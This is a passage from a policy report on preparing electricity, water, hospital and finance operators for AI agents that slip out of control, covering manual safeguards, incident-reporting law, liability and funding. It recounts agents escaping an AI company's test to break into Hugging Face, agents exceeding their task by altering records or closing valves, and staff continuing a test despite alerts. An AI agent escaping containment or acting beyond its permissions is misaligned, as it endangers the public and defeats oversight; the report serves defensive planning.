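- Agree with each large data centre whom to call, how fast it may reduce its demand and how fast it may come back. Hold some power stations and batteries ready to cut output or absorb power, because reserves that can only add power are no help here.
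- Choose the boundaries of possible islands in advance, and practise separating and rejoining them without AI tools.
- Slip a few conflicting maintenance requests into the AI's nightly review, and count how many get past both the agents and the staff. Remove them before anyone could act on them.

### Water

Water companies use AI mostly to forecast demand, find leaks and schedule pumps. Many small companies have not bought any AI tools, although the remote-monitoring products they buy from vendors may contain AI.

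Water utilities usually have more time than a power company. In February 2021 the setting for lye, a caustic chemical, at the waterworks of Oldsmar, Florida, jumped from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An employee noticed and reversed the change before anyone knew the cause. The county sheriff said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers, and that other checks would have caught the change. Officials announced a hack, but a former city manager later said an employee had probably made a mistake.

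Pressure is the exception. When a valve stops moving water suddenly, a pressure wave runs back along the pipe:

rise in pressure = density of water × speed of the wave × change in the water's speed.

When a valve suddenly stops water moving at 1 metre a second, the pressure rise is the water's density times the speed of the pressure wave times the change in flow speed. With a wave speed of 1,200 metres a second, that is 1,000 × 1,200 × 1 = 1.2 million pascals, or 12 bar, on top of a normal pressure of perhaps 5 bar, which can burst an old main. In a pipe 3 kilometres long, any closure quicker than about five seconds causes the full rise, because the wave takes that long to travel to the far end and back. An agent that can close valves quickly could do the damage before anyone saw an alarm. Operators can prevent this by fitting gears that make the valve take several minutes to close, whatever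 command it receives.

Other safeguards that don't rely on software include storage tanks, hand-operated valves and sampling by hand. American drinking water rules require waterworks that treat river or lake water for more than 3,300 people to continuously measure the chlorine in the water they send out. If the analyser fails, the rules already allow staff to take a sample by hand every four hours instead, for up to five working days.

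That rule suits a broken instrument better than an agent that may be changing the dose. At 100 litres a second, 1,440 cubic metres of water leave the works in the four hours between samples. Staff who distrust the agent should therefore test much more often until the dose is back under local control. They should test for chlorine, which takes minutes, because a standard test for bacteria takes most of a day.

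The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small. Under a 2018 law, systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to their automated systems, and update an emergency plan every five years. Smaller systems don't have to do either. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to the states' regular inspections, but it withdrew the requirement that October after several states and water industry groups challenged it in court. Neither the law nor the withdrawn requirement deals specifically with AI agents.

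Loss of control could take away the water sector's main advantage, which is the time that stored water gives operators to fix a problem. Suppose one vendor's agent schedules pumps for 50 towns and goes wrong in all of them on the same night. Each town has a day's water in its tank, which is enough time for an engineer to fix one town. If the same engineer covers all 50 towns and can visit five a day, the last town waits ten days.

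- Put the pumps and chemical feeds on local control first, then test the chlorine by hand every half hour.
- Decide beforehand which warning to give the public. Boiling kills germs but does not remove most chemicals. Until staff know whether the agent added too little or too much, they should tell people not to drink the water at all.
- Agree with neighbouring utilities to share trained people, through the mutual-aid networks that most American states already have. Send them first to the towns with the least water in storage.
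- Fit slow gears to any large valve that a remote system can close.

### Hospitals

In hospitals, AI drafts doctors' notes, marks suspicious areas on scans and predicts which patients will get worse. Much of this is clinical decision support, software that advises staff about a particular patient. Agents have begun to handle bookings, bills and messages. These tasks matter less to safety unless the agent can also write in the patient's record.

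A tool can give poor advice for years without anyone losing control of it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested a vendor's warning tool for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on about 38,000 stays at one American hospital system (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The tool missed 67 per cent of the patients who had sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. These figures come from an older statistical model in one hospital system, so they are weak evidence about current products, but they show why a hospital has to test a tool on its own patients.

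In a hospital, how soon harm occurs depends on the patient. Someone whose ventilator stops can suffer brain damage within minutes. A wrong drug may take minutes or days to cause harm, and a wrong bed assignment may cause none. A single time limit would not work for the whole hospital, so each ward needs its own.

Hospitals have the best manual safeguards of the four sectors, because trained people are beside the patient around the clock. A nurse can squeeze air into a patient's lungs with a hand-held bag, take a pulse and check a drug label against a paper chart. But each nurse can ventilate only one patient this way, so a ward that can cope with one failed ventilator may not have enough staff to cope with eight.

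Medical device law covers some of the AI that hospitals use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats patients, but exempts some decision support software if it lets a health professional independently review the basis of its advice and doesn't analyse medical images. The FDA also lets the maker of an AI device obtain approval in advance for specified future changes, so a device may legally behave differently after an update that the hospital never examined. An agent that assigns beds may not count as a medical device, even though a patient could die if it makes a bad decision about intensive care.

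Other American rules concern emergencies. Health privacy regulations require hospitals to have a plan for continuing critical work when their electronic systems fail, and hospitals that treat Medicare patients must test their emergency plans twice a year. Hospitals call the paper-based routines for such failures downtime procedures. An ordinary software fault tested many hospitals in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a bad update worldwide. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) reports signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose systems the researchers could observe.

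Hospital staff know when an outage has made records unavailable, but they may not notice if an AI agent exceeds its task and introduces an error. For example, if an agent merged two patients' files while cleaning up duplicates, one patient's penicillin allergy might disappear from the record, and a doctor would have no reason to ask about it. The existing downtime procedure could spread the error, because many hospitals print their emergency charts from the same record.

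Another problem is "shadow AI", Thapa and colleagues' term for systems that staff use without any formal review. A doctor who pastes a difficult case into a public chatbot during an outage may be using the same model that the hospital has just disconnected.

- Print each ward's drug and allergy lists at fixed times, more often in intensive care, and keep several earlier sets. If an agent has altered records, staff can go back to a set from before it started.
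- Give every AI system a bedside rule. Staff may switch off an advisory tool at any time, but nobody disconnects a system that affects a life-supporting machine until a clinician is at the patient's side with a replacement ready.
- Let the nurse in charge declare downtime on one ward, so that staff don't have to wait for the whole hospital to do so.
- Afterwards, enter the paper notes before any AI comes back. A model that reads a record with eight hours missing may conclude that a patient has had no painkillers and recommend a second dose.

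### Finance

Banks have used machine learning for years to detect fraud, assess loans and trade. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75 per cent of the firms that answered their survey used AI. Only 2 per cent of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Both figures predate the widespread use of AI agents.

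Errors spread fastest in finance. On 1 August 2012, the trading company Knight Capital had new software on only seven of its eight servers, and the eighth began to run old code. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. Staff looking for the fault made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Knight's system had sent automatic emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody had acted on them.

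Knight's software ran the wrong instructions and was not AI, but the case still applies to AI agents. It shows how much damage software can do through a valid account in 45 minutes, and how a hurried repair can add to that damage. Cutting the connection to the market would have stopped the orders without anyone needing to understand the fault.

Finance uses delays and separate limits in place of physical safeguards. It also relies on legal power to cancel some transactions and on spare capital. Faster payments leave less room for delays and cancellations. Banks in the euro area now have to complete an instant payment within ten seconds, and the money may be hard to recover. An agent that sent €10,000 to a new recipient every second would send €6 million in ten minutes. A separate limit of €200,000 an hour for new recipients would stop it after 20 seconds.

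Exchanges have the best-known automatic halts. Unless it is late in the session, American share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent it stops for the day. Much shorter halts can also work. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, a five-second halt in one futures market was enough for prices to stop falling and begin to recover. A halt gives people time but does not repair a model, so if the same faulty system is still connected when trading resumes, it may send the same orders again.

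Financial regulators also have the most developed rules about models. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and another American bank regulator asked banks to list their models, have them tested by people who did not build them, and monitor how they perform in use. This is good practice for any sector. But the guidance defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and an agent that moves money does more than produce estimates. Testing its estimates would not show what it does when a payment fails.

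The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers, plan how to leave those that support critical functions, and test their systems. They must send a first report of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. European authorities can supervise the most important suppliers directly. These duties cover an AI service much as they cover any other outside technology. If an AI agent breached its limits and was caught within a minute, the breach would probably not count as a major incident, so regulators may never be told about it.

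The most distinctive danger in finance is that many firms may use the same model. Suppose ten banks each run a model with a 1 per cent chance of a serious error in a given year. If the models fail independently, the chance that two or more banks go wrong in the same year is about 0.4 per cent, and the chance that all ten do is practically zero. If all ten use one model with one fault, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all go wrong together. Each bank's own risk is 1 per cent in both cases, so its validators could do their job perfectly without detecting the difference.

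Loss of control could make this worse if the shared model starts to pursue goals outside its instructions, because the banks would then sell the same shares or block the same customers without understanding why. Supervisors can see part of this risk in DORA's registers if vendors disclose whose model their product uses.

- Give risk staff outside the trading desk a switch that cancels an agent's open orders and removes its access. EU rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders at once. Decide beforehand who will manage the investments the agent leaves behind.
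- Hold large or unusual payments to new recipients for a set time, and enforce the total limit on a computer that the agent cannot reach.
- Keep a simpler model from a different source running in parallel. Staff can switch to it during a trading halt.
- Before restarting, compare the firm's records with those of the exchange, the central bank or the other party to each trade. The agent may have altered the firm's own.

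### The four sectors compared

| | Electricity | Water | Hospitals | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses of AI in 2026 | Inspecting equipment, managing outages | Forecasts, leaks, pump schedules | Notes, scans, warnings about patients | Fraud, loans, trading |
| Time to harm | Seconds to days | Usually hours, but seconds for pressure | Minutes to days, depending on the patient | Seconds to minutes |
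| Safeguards without software | Spinning mass, hand-operated breakers | Tanks, slow valves, hand sampling | Staff at the bedside, paper charts | Few: legal reversal, spare capital |
| Main rules | NERC standards, including CIP | Drinking water rules, emergency plans | Device law, emergency planning | Model risk guidance, DORA, trading rules |
| What loss of control adds | Shutting down AI can upset the grid | Many small utilities need help at once | Records that are present but wrong | Many firms make the same error |
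| Best first step | Automatic relay, then a call to the data centre | Local control and a hand test | A clinician goes to the patient | Cut access to the market and payments |

The order of the first steps should therefore differ by sector. In finance, disconnecting the agent usually limits the damage immediately, but in a hospital it could harm a patient if nobody has prepared a replacement. A water company generally has time to check before acting. A grid company has to make its most urgent decisions years ahead, when engineers set the relays.

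### What each could borrow from nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear regulators have started to sort AI by how much it decides. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) describes levels ranging from AI that helps a person decide, to AI that decides under supervision, to AI that acts with no person involved. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), regulators from Canada, Britain and the United States look at autonomy together with the consequences of a failure. Neither paper is binding or based on long experience of AI running a reactor.

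An older nuclear practice may be more useful. A plant's licence states which safety equipment must be working while the reactor runs. If any of it fails, staff have a fixed time to repair it or shut the reactor down. A power company could similarly require staff to disconnect an AI agent that controls batteries within an hour if the independent relay is out of service. A waterworks could require a trained person on call and a working hand pump whenever its agent is running. These conditions would reveal the slow decay of safeguards that goes unnoticed while the AI performs well.

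Water companies could also rank AI features the way nuclear engineers rank equipment. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* explains that nuclear engineers distinguish "safety-related" systems from those "important to safety" and from the rest of the plant. A utility with one engineer cannot examine every AI feature equally, so it should spend most of its time on the few that can affect disinfection or pressure.

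In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It also warns against treating AI like a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and use it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers AI that assists or works with people, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Both regulators would allow AI gradually, starting where a failure would do the least harm.

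Hospitals could immediately adopt the distinction between learned and learning AI by refusing clinical tools that change between approved versions. They could also copy airlines, which train pilots on the differences between variants of an aircraft. Before a new version of a prescription checker goes live, pharmacists would spend an hour studying cases where the old and new versions give different results.

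Finance could learn most from how aviation reports near misses. Since 1976 American pilots and controllers have been able to send confidential reports to a system that NASA runs and the aviation regulator funds. A pilot who reports an unintended violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A similar neutral body could collect banks' reports of AI agents that exceeded their limits, remove the names, and identify when several reports involve the same model. Banks would have to trust it not to pass the reports to competitors or enforcement staff.

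Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after automatic software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had passed certification, and the manuals pilots received before the first crash did not describe the software. The software was not AI, but the waterworks with the dosing agent has the same weakness because it relies on a single chlorine analyser.

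The nuclear and airline industries have more resources than most infrastructure operators. A reactor has a large staff and inspectors on site, and an airline can send its crews to simulators. A town with two water workers can't match that, but it can write a one-page list of what must be working before the AI agent may run.

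## Who should do the work and bear the cost: operators, AI developers or governments?

A nuclear plant's licence obliges its owner to keep the safety equipment working. Almost no law yet imposes a similar duty for an AI agent at a waterworks. The closest laws require operators to deal with cyberattacks or AI developers to deal with catastrophes, and an agent that disrupts one town's water may fall under neither.

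### Which duties are binding?

The table lists the most relevant laws as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Who must act | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk AI | Vendors and operators of AI that serves as a safety component | Manage risks, keep logs, ensure human oversight, report serious incidents | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | Reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
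| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Mostly medium-sized and large operators in listed sectors | Manage cyber risks, report significant incidents | In force through national laws |
| CIRCIA, the US incident reporting law | Infrastructure operators | Report major cyber incidents and ransom payments | Passed in 2022, reporting not yet compulsory |
| SB 53, California | Developers of the largest models | Publish safety plans, report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
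| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, Australia | Owners and operators of critical assets | Run a risk management programme, report cyber incidents | In force |

The ten American practices on control incidents, CISA's guidance on AI in operational technology and the EU's Code of Practice are all voluntary, but sector regulators set binding rules, such as NERC's for the high-voltage grid.

The AI Act is the only law in the table with specific rules for AI inside infrastructure. EU legislators postponed these rules from August 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of these standards, according to European Parliament Research's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

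Even in 2027 the rules will cover few systems. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions: the AI must be a safety component, it must help to run one of the listed services (electricity, gas, heating, water, roads and digital infrastructure), and the operator must be a "critical entity", a status that the government assigns. AI in use before December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030.

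A safety component directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, lists an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as a safety component, but excludes tools that forecast electricity demand or short-term imbalances on the grid. The Commission excludes the imbalance tool even though it accepts that errors in those forecasts could affect the grid's stability.

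This approach is poorly suited to loss of control because it classifies AI by its intended use. The chlorine agent's job is to keep the dose in range as cheaply as possible. Its vendor could call that optimisation, which the draft guidelines exclude, and a regulator could reply that disinfection protects health. Both arguments are about the agent's job, but what it could do outside that job depends on its permissions. Operators don't have to wait for this dispute to be settled, since they can require high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents. McCann FitzGerald notes that they can do so without telling the vendor whether they are critical entities. A small utility that is not a critical entity could make the same demand.

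Australia's law is broader. Operators must identify the material risks to their assets and minimise or eliminate them as far as reasonably practicable, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains. They must consider cyber hazards including misuse and unauthorised control of their systems, which seems wide enough to cover an AI agent that exceeds its task. The law contained no duty specific to AI when the firm described it in 2024.

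### Who must tell whom after an incident?

Suppose the power distributor from the earlier scenario, which uses no AI agents, finds at 8 a.m. on Monday that six substations have stopped responding. Agents that escaped from a test at an AI company have come in through a contractor's connection, but nobody is hurt.

| Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor in the EU | National cybersecurity authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report a month after that |
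| Distributor in the US | CISA | None yet, 72 hours once CIRCIA's rule takes effect |
| Distributor in Australia | National cyber security centre | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 hours |
| Developer, under the EU AI Act | AI Office | Without undue delay, or two days under the voluntary code for the worst disruptions of infrastructure |
| Developer, under SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, but only for a critical safety incident |
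| Developer, under any of these laws | The distributor | No general duty |

A distributor in the EU would therefore have to send its early warning by Tuesday morning and the fuller report by Thursday morning. The developer's deadlines start only when it learns of its own part in the incident, which may be much later.

In the United States, CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final CIRCIA rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA under its general reporting rules. CISA's 2024 proposal covered water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, which would leave out most of the country's water systems, and many commenters wanted an even narrower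 scope.

Other agencies already require incident reports. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, notes that a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule to the existing ones, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

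California's SB 53 would probably not apply to the six disabled substations, since there were no casualties. Under the law, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other categories cover catastrophic harm, stolen models that lead to injury, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the substation incident falls far below that threshold.

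#### If the operator's own AI caused it

The duties change if a high-risk AI system that the distributor bought causes the disruption. Once the rules for such systems apply, the distributor will have to inform the vendor "immediately". Under the Commission's draft guidance, that means within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The vendor will then have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption to the authorities.

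The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples of "irreversible" damage: contaminated water, lost patient records that nobody can reconstruct, or a substation that takes years to replace. A blackout that lasts a day and damages nothing would not qualify. If the vendor doesn't yet know whether the damage is permanent, it should send an initial report anyway.

The AI Act's reporting duty has a large exception. Where an equivalent reporting law such as NIS2 already applies, companies only have to report violations of fundamental rights under the Act, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. This spares them from reporting twice, but a NIS2 report goes to a cybersecurity authority, which may not pass it to the people who supervise AI. As the Act is worded, the exception depends on which laws bind the vendor, so a software company outside NIS2 might still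 have the full reporting duty.

Under the Act, the vendor must also tell the authorities before it alters the AI system in a way that could affect the search for causes. Software updates, configuration changes and edited logs can count as such alterations under the draft guidance. An operator can immediately cut off the agent's access at the controllers, because this leaves the AI unchanged. It should also ask the vendor to hold back any corrective update until somebody has saved the old version.

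#### Will the authorities recognise it?

According to Mascellino, the new reporting form CISA issued in November distinguishes malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, and uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of how attackers behave. None of those categories describes an AI agent acting without anyone's instructions. An operator whose own agent misused a valid account might tick "insider threat", and CISA would then count the case with those involving disgruntled employees. Until the forms change, an operator that suspects an AI agent should say so explicitly.

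### What could the developer know that the operator never hears?

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how long a warning can take even when a developer cooperates. OpenAI found the agents' traces on 20 July, nine days after the break-in, and warned Hugging Face the same day, but the laws in the table would not have required it to. If the case had qualified under SB 53 and OpenAI had taken the full 15 days to report it, California would have heard on 4 August, 24 days after the break-in. The state may share such reports with other government bodies, but it does not have to tell the victim, and the reports are exempt from public records requests.

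Operators are even less likely to hear about near misses. An escaped AI agent might copy a waterworks' network plan and a contractor's password, then stop because its test has ended. The waterworks has nothing to report because nothing there has failed, and the developer probably has no duty to report either, since it has caused no injury or disruption. But the password still works, and another agent or a criminal who finds it can use it.

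It is also unclear how far the rules cover unreleased models, such as the research model behind most of the July agents. The duties the EU imposes apply to models on the European market.

NIST IR 8621, the report on NIST's May 2026 workshop, confirms that people in the field worry about these gaps. More than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere discussed how to manage AI incidents. They left several areas for future work, including monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and deciding how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. NIST also plans to update its general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents and to explore new resources for model developers.

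The way NIST has divided the work could also leave a gap. In slides for the workshop, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed one line of work on attacks against AI systems and another on harm from AI misuse or malfunction, including failures in critical infrastructure. In the substation case, the distributor would use the ordinary cybersecurity guide and the developer would use the guide on malfunctions, so someone still has to write the step that tells them to contact each other.

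A government could cheaply relay developers' warnings to utilities by running one office that developers can call at any hour and that keeps an emergency contact for each utility. CISA has done something similar for ransomware. In 2023 it warned organisations more than 1,200 times that attackers were in their networks but had not yet locked any files.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that share such warnings from some lawsuits, but this protection will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to the CyberEyeQ Newsletter. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that associations of infrastructure operators have asked Congress to renew the law for ten years, citing AI threats as a reason. Congress wrote the law for cyber threats, so a renewal could also clarify whether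 it protects a developer that reports its own misbehaving agent.

### Where should the effort go first?

Many security specialists think operators should fix basic security before they consider loss of control. CISA's finding in its November alert that attackers' AI agents exploit the same weaknesses as before supports this view. A utility that takes its pump controllers off the open internet shuts out foreign intruders, criminals' AI agents and escaped research agents with the same afternoon's work. A small waterworks has one engineer, so time spent on exotic scenarios delays basic fixes such as changing the default password.

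Most basic security is meant to keep outsiders out, but an AI agent that the operator has installed is already inside with a valid account. Some basic measures, such as dividing networks and limiting permissions, still restrict what the agent can do. Others, such as patching software, do little to stop it from sending a permitted command at a dangerous moment. Patching also doesn't help a hospital whose two AI products stop working because a developer has withdrawn the model they share.

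Researchers at RAND and elsewhere therefore want preparation aimed at loss of control itself. The best evidence for this view is that OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June despite an alert about similar behaviour. They were skilled people at a leading AI company, but ordinary security habits were not enough for them to judge how serious the alert was. Night-shift staff at a power company would probably do no better without a rule written in advance.

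Operators do not need a separate programme for AI, since most of the preparation also serves for other emergencies. Critics can argue that such a programme would compete with urgent repairs, and that nobody has documented an infrastructure operator's own agent breaching its limits. Operators can instead add a few measures specific to AI to their existing plans: a list of agents and their permissions, a review at each model update, a tested way to cut agents off, and access to the vendor's logs. An operator that runs no agents and uses no products that contain them can reasonably put the basics first, but one with an agent that can write to equipment should not delay these measures.

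A third group would place the duty on AI developers. Economists often argue that responsibility for an accident should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, and here that seems to be the developer. It can stop every copy of a model that it runs, whereas thousands of utilities would each have to build a defence. OpenAI could have prevented the July attack by ending its test at the first signs of trouble, and Hugging Face would not have had to do anything.

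That same history shows why operators cannot rely on developers for prevention, since OpenAI saw the warning signs and carried on. A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model that others have downloaded, and it doesn't know that a particular valve feeds a dialysis clinic. Its main remedy is to switch the model off, which would interrupt every service that depends on it. Stricter control by developers therefore makes it more important that operators can run without the AI.

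The three groups can all be right, because each party can do something that the others cannot. The table shows an inferred division of the work on that basis.

| Party | What it alone can do | Duty that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | See what its agents did and stop every copy it runs | Warn affected operators within hours, near misses included, and give notice before withdrawing a model where possible |
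| Vendor | Decide how a model connects to its product | Supply logs, announce model changes, and make the product work with the AI off |
| Operator | Decide what AI can reach in the plant | Enforce limits in the controllers and practise running without the AI |
| Government | Compel reports and compare them across companies | Pass warnings on quickly, and help towns that cannot pay |

The duties in the developer's row differ most from current law. A duty to warn would cost a developer little compared with its existing safety work, and would also help operators that have bought no AI.

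### Who pays?

Much of the cost is fixed, so it falls hardest on small utilities. The waterworks in the earlier example spent a hypothetical $200,000 a year on training, drills and manual controls, or $20 for each of its 10,000 customers. A utility with 500 customers that needed the same measures would have to charge each of them $400.

Towns can cut costs by sharing staff. American rural water associations already employ technicians who travel between small systems to help them. If 25 utilities shared a specialist in AI and control systems who cost $150,000 a year, each would pay $6,000 and get about nine working days a year. That is enough time to review an AI agent's permissions and run a drill, but if a model they all used failed, the specialist could not be on site at all 25 utilities at once.

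Federal funding has so far been modest. A 2021 law provided $1 billion over four years for the cybersecurity of state and local governments. Even if all of it had gone to the roughly 50,000 community water systems, each would have received an average of about $5,000 a year.

The OT Cyber Coalition's November 2026 report places part of the responsibility for change on the US government. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover stronger baseline cybersecurity, AI-enabled cyber defences for OT, and resilience during disruptions. Baseline security and resilience are useful whatever causes the next incident, so they are safer uses of public money. The case for AI-enabled defences needs closer scrutiny because the coalition's members include companies that sell industrial security products. A utility with no spare engineers may also benefit more from hiring a trained person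 than from adding another tool.

The government also needs staff to carry out such plans. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that CISA was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies in September while it finished the CIRCIA rule. New recruits take time to learn how a waterworks runs, and an agency short of staff will struggle to turn thousands of reports into useful warnings.

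#### Recovering the cost through prices

A city that owns its waterworks can usually raise water prices itself, if voters accept it. A private utility generally needs a regulator's approval and has to show that the spending is prudent. This is difficult when the spending is meant to guard against loss of control of AI, because the company has no record of past incidents to cite. A finance director will find it easier to justify a hand-operated pump as protection against floods, ransomware and AI together than against AI alone.

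The usual American method of setting utility prices also favours spending on equipment over spending on staff. A private utility earns a return on what it invests in plant, but at best gets back what it spends on wages and training. At a 9 per cent return, a $1 million control system initially earns the owners $90,000 a year, while $1 million spent on training drills earns them nothing. Companies therefore have a reason to buy a second controller rather than train the crew to work without either one.

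Since 2023, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has let power companies apply to treat some voluntary cybersecurity expenses as an investment and earn a return on them for a few years. State regulators could do the same for the cost of practicing running plants without AI, if the company shows the results of its drills. Customers would pay slightly more, so the regulator should first check that the crew can run the plant without AI.

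### Can insurance or the courts cover the loss?

An operator should not assume that its insurance covers an AI agent. Cyber policies often cover unauthorised access, but the operator authorised its agent's access. Many cyber policies also exclude failures of power or telecommunications networks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The operator can ask its insurer in writing whether it would pay if the agent, using its own account, stopped the pumps without instructions.

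Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because a model that many customers share can fail for all of them at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 waterworks, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $20 million loss. The insurer expects to pay an average of $20 million a year. If the losses are independent, a reserve of $100 million is enough in more than 999 years out of 1,000. If they all come from one shared model, the insurer faces a $2 billion loss about once a century. Governments already back private insurers for some disasters of this kind, such as large terrorist attacks, and might have to do the same for AI.

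Suing the vendor may not recover much either. Software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. If the waterworks pays $60,000 a year for its agent and an overdose costs the town $20 million, the vendor would owe at most 0.3 per cent of the damage. An operator with bargaining power could ask for a higher limit in a narrow case, such as when the agent sends commands that its documentation rules out.

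The distributor whose substations crashed has no contract with the developer. It could sue for negligence, but the law on agents that act without instructions is largely untested. Courts in many American states reject negligence claims when the only loss is financial, and a controller that only needs new software may not count as damaged property. The distributor would also have to prove whose agent was responsible, which Hugging Face could not do in its own incident until OpenAI came forward.

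In the EU, a revised product liability directive applies from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so people can claim compensation for injuries or damage to private property caused by a defective product without proving that the maker was negligent. A utility cannot use the directive to recover its own lost revenue or the cost of rebuilding its controllers. It would have to pay these costs itself, pass them on to its customers or try to recover them through an ordinary lawsuit.
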